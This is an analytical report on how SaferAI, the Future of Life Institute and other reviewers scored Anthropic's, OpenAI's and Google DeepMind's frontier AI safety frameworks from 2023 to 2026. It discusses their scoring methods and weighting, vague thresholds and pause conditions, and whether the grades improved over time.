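| FSF 1.0 | D: a 6x buffer, but a testing interval just as large | F: outside involvement left to future work |
| RSP 2024 | C: several layers of defence, but no fixed buffer | C: a yearly outside review, limited to procedure |

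RSP 2023 scores higher than OpenAI's framework on robustness but lower on external scrutiny, so their ranking depends on which criterion a reviewer cares about more. The individual grades are also debatable. For example, a reviewer who valued OpenAI's search for unknown dangers more highly could reasonably give its framework a C for robustness.

The feasibility criterion has a drawback, because a company can make its commitments easy to keep by promising very little. Google DeepMind might score well on it for that reason. Alaga and colleagues therefore advised against combining the grades into a simple average. In a footnote, they suggested that reviewers who did want a single score could multiply the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, the three groups into which the criteria fall. Suppose that one framework scores 1, 5 and 5 out of 5, and another scores 3, 3 and 3. The first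 has the higher average, 3.7 against 3, but the lower product:

1 × 5 × 5 = 25

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Multiplying therefore penalises a framework that is transparent and easy to follow but wouldn't prevent a disaster. The suggested formula also multiplies each score by a weight, but this doesn't work as intended, because doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles every framework's total and leaves their order unchanged. To make effectiveness count for more, a reviewer would have to raise its score to a power, for example by squaring it.

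### The first published scores

SaferAI published its first company ratings on 2 October 2024, two weeks before Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect. It assessed how companies looked for flaws in their models, analysed threats and reduced risks. Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate", according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024). SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and the French company Mistral "very weak". xAI scored zero because it had published almost nothing on the subject.

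The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) followed on 11 December. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, to grade six companies. The experts received evidence on 42 indicators in six areas. Eight indicators concerned safety frameworks, including their thresholds, their conditions for pausing and whether companies followed them. The experts were told to grade on an absolute scale, like that of American universities, with 4 points for an A and 0 for an F.

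Anthropic's framework received 1.67 points, OpenAI's 0.90 and Google DeepMind's 0.80. The institute rounded down to the nearest letter grade, so Anthropic got a D+, just short of the 1.7 needed for a C-, and the other two got a D-. Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI hadn't published frameworks, but each still received 0.35, only 0.45 points less than Google DeepMind received for FSF 1.0.

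The experts thought the frameworks did some good but couldn't protect the public from unacceptable risks. They preferred Anthropic's because it gave more detail on how the company would carry it out. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written too little for outsiders to judge whether their frameworks would work. The experts also found none of the companies had properly specified when it would pause. That criticism seems too strong for Anthropic, whose policy at the time specified exactly when training had to stop, but reasonable for Google DeepMind.

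OpenAI declined to take part in the institute's survey, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind only pointed to material they had already published. Companies that didn't engage with the survey lost one grade step in the transparency section. This lowered their overall score by only about 0.05 points, too little to change the order of the leading companies.

### Words and conduct

The Future of Life Institute's panel rated OpenAI's framework slightly above Google DeepMind's but gave OpenAI a lower overall score, 1.32 to 1.55. The overall score is the average of all six areas, and more than half of Google DeepMind's lead came from the section on current harms, which included watermarks, carbon offsets and resistance to jailbreaks. Readers who saw only the overall grades could easily have concluded that Google DeepMind had the better framework.

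Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI's beta framework would be fairly good if the company followed its spirit, but in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* he doubted that it would. He accused OpenAI of breaking its promise of computing power for alignment research and driving out leading safety staff. The company had also released GPT-4o in May 2024 without its scorecard. He and Stein-Perlman both noticed that OpenAI shared its models with Microsoft, which wasn't bound by the framework, so even perfect rules at OpenAI might not have kept a dangerous model out of use.

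Other reviewers deliberately ignored the companies' conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks for SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale for each criterion ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary approach, and a firm commitment earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, compared with a median of 18%.

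These scores are for the successors of the first frameworks, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's narrow lead depends on governance, as the four parts of the score show:

| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |

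Each of the four parts counts for 25% of the total. Without governance, OpenAI would average 33% and Anthropic 29%, and OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19%. Because Anthropic's one-point lead depends so heavily on the weights, the two companies are effectively tied. The gap between Google DeepMind and both companies is too large to be explained by the weights.

Google DeepMind finished one point behind Meta, but led it by 20% to 5% on AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses companies' safety practices more broadly. Stelling and colleagues explained that Meta had described its threat scenarios and its plans for monitoring released models more explicitly, while Google DeepMind had used vaguer language. Both results can be right, because a company may do good safety work but promise little, or make detailed promises and not keep them. Stelling and colleagues noted,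 for example, that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, even though it had promised in its framework to share test results.

Scoring only the text is fairer to small companies that publish little research, and it avoids treating a test that a company ran once as a promise for the future. But promises are easy to make for a company whose models are far from dangerous. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Naver scored 90% for board oversight but only 10% overall. SaferAI also disclosed a possible conflict of interest, because it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

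A text-based score can also miss thresholds that are set too high, which was Stein-Perlman's biggest worry. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company had defined its thresholds, not whether it had set them at the right level. A clear threshold could score well even if a model would cross it only when it was already extremely dangerous. SaferAI had raised this problem among its criticisms of OpenAI in early 2024.

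### How bad is 34%?

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic a low score, but they used an aspirational standard based on practices that other industries had developed over decades. A framework could therefore be adequate without scoring 100%. They calculated that a company would score only 54% even if it copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion from all twelve frameworks. Anthropic's score was 63% of that figure, OpenAI's was 61% and Google DeepMind's was 37%.

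Comparing companies with one another helps put pressure on the laggards, because the leaders have already shown that a better promise is possible. But only an absolute standard can show that all the companies share a failing or have all become worse. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so they all scored zero on that criterion and it didn't affect the ranking. Anthropic could also stay in first place while every company weakened its promises.

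The grade also depends on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues accepted that flexible wording may suit a company that is still learning to manage new risks, and concluded that existing frameworks were better suited to that purpose than to holding companies to account. This is a reasonable defence of the early texts, particularly FSF 1.0, but it is harder to accept for later versions because governments now treat the frameworks as evidence of companies' promises. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) made a less demanding comparison, looking only at the basic structure of the three companies' policies, and found that they had similar "bones".

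Despite their different methods, the reviewers repeatedly found some of the same faults, most often vague thresholds. The Federation of American Scientists thought reasonable people would disagree about what counted as a "substantial" increase in risk under RSP 2023. After the 2024 rewrite, *The current state of RSPs* still found Anthropic's thresholds "imprecise" and its standards "abstract". In 2025, all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Reviewers also repeatedly asked for more independent oversight and firmer conditions for pausing.

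The reviewers influenced one another, so their agreement is a little less impressive than it looks. The Future of Life Institute based its frameworks section partly on work by METR and GovAI and named SaferAI's ratings as an inspiration. Bengio, who sat on the institute's panel, had publicly endorsed those ratings. But anyone can check the complaint about thresholds by reading the frameworks, so it doesn't depend on the reviewers' independence.

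### Did the grades improve?

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the reviewers changed what they measured. The Future of Life Institute's company-wide scores also cover much more than frameworks.

| Rating | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024: all public documents | 2.2 out of 5 | Weak | Weak |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2024: frameworks | 1.67 (D+) | 0.90 (D-) | 0.80 (D-) |
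| Future of Life Institute, December 2024: whole company | 2.13 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | 1.55 (D+) |
| SaferAI, July 2025: frameworks | 35% | 33% | 20% |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025: frameworks | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026: whole company | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) |

Anthropic's first SaferAI score was 2.2 out of 5, or 44%, so it appears to have lost nine points by July 2025. SaferAI considered all of a company's public documents in 2024, including its research and reports on individual models, but later considered only its framework, although Semafor described the second round as "the same analysis" of newer frameworks. A company that published a lot could lose points through this change alone, so we can't tell from the two scores how much of the fall, if any, was due to RSP 2024. The institute's first index doesn't help either, because its experts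 never graded RSP 2023.

There is better evidence of decline at Google DeepMind, because Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of its framework using the same criteria. In version 2.0, the company said it "will" update a released model's safety case as it learned more about the threats, but in version 3.0 it said only that it "may". It also replaced a numerical example of how much a model would have to speed up AI research (double the 2020–2024 rate) with a vaguer reference to historical rates. Both changes lowered its scores. Google DeepMind might have had good reasons for them, but it didn't publish any. OpenAI had also removed the team's duty to search for unknown dangers, which was in its beta framework. By 2025, nine of the twelve companies scored zero on finding such dangers, and none scored above 10%.

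By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic the best score in every area and ranked OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third overall. But Fortune (2025) reported that few grades were above a C, and that the experts had relied on public material and on survey answers from five of the eight companies.

By the following summer, all three companies had higher overall scores than in 2024, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI had gained almost a full point. But the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index also grades governance, transparency and documented harms, so a company can raise its overall grade while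 weakening one of its most important promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) acknowledged that companies had published fuller frameworks but concluded that these had "weak teeth", because some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.
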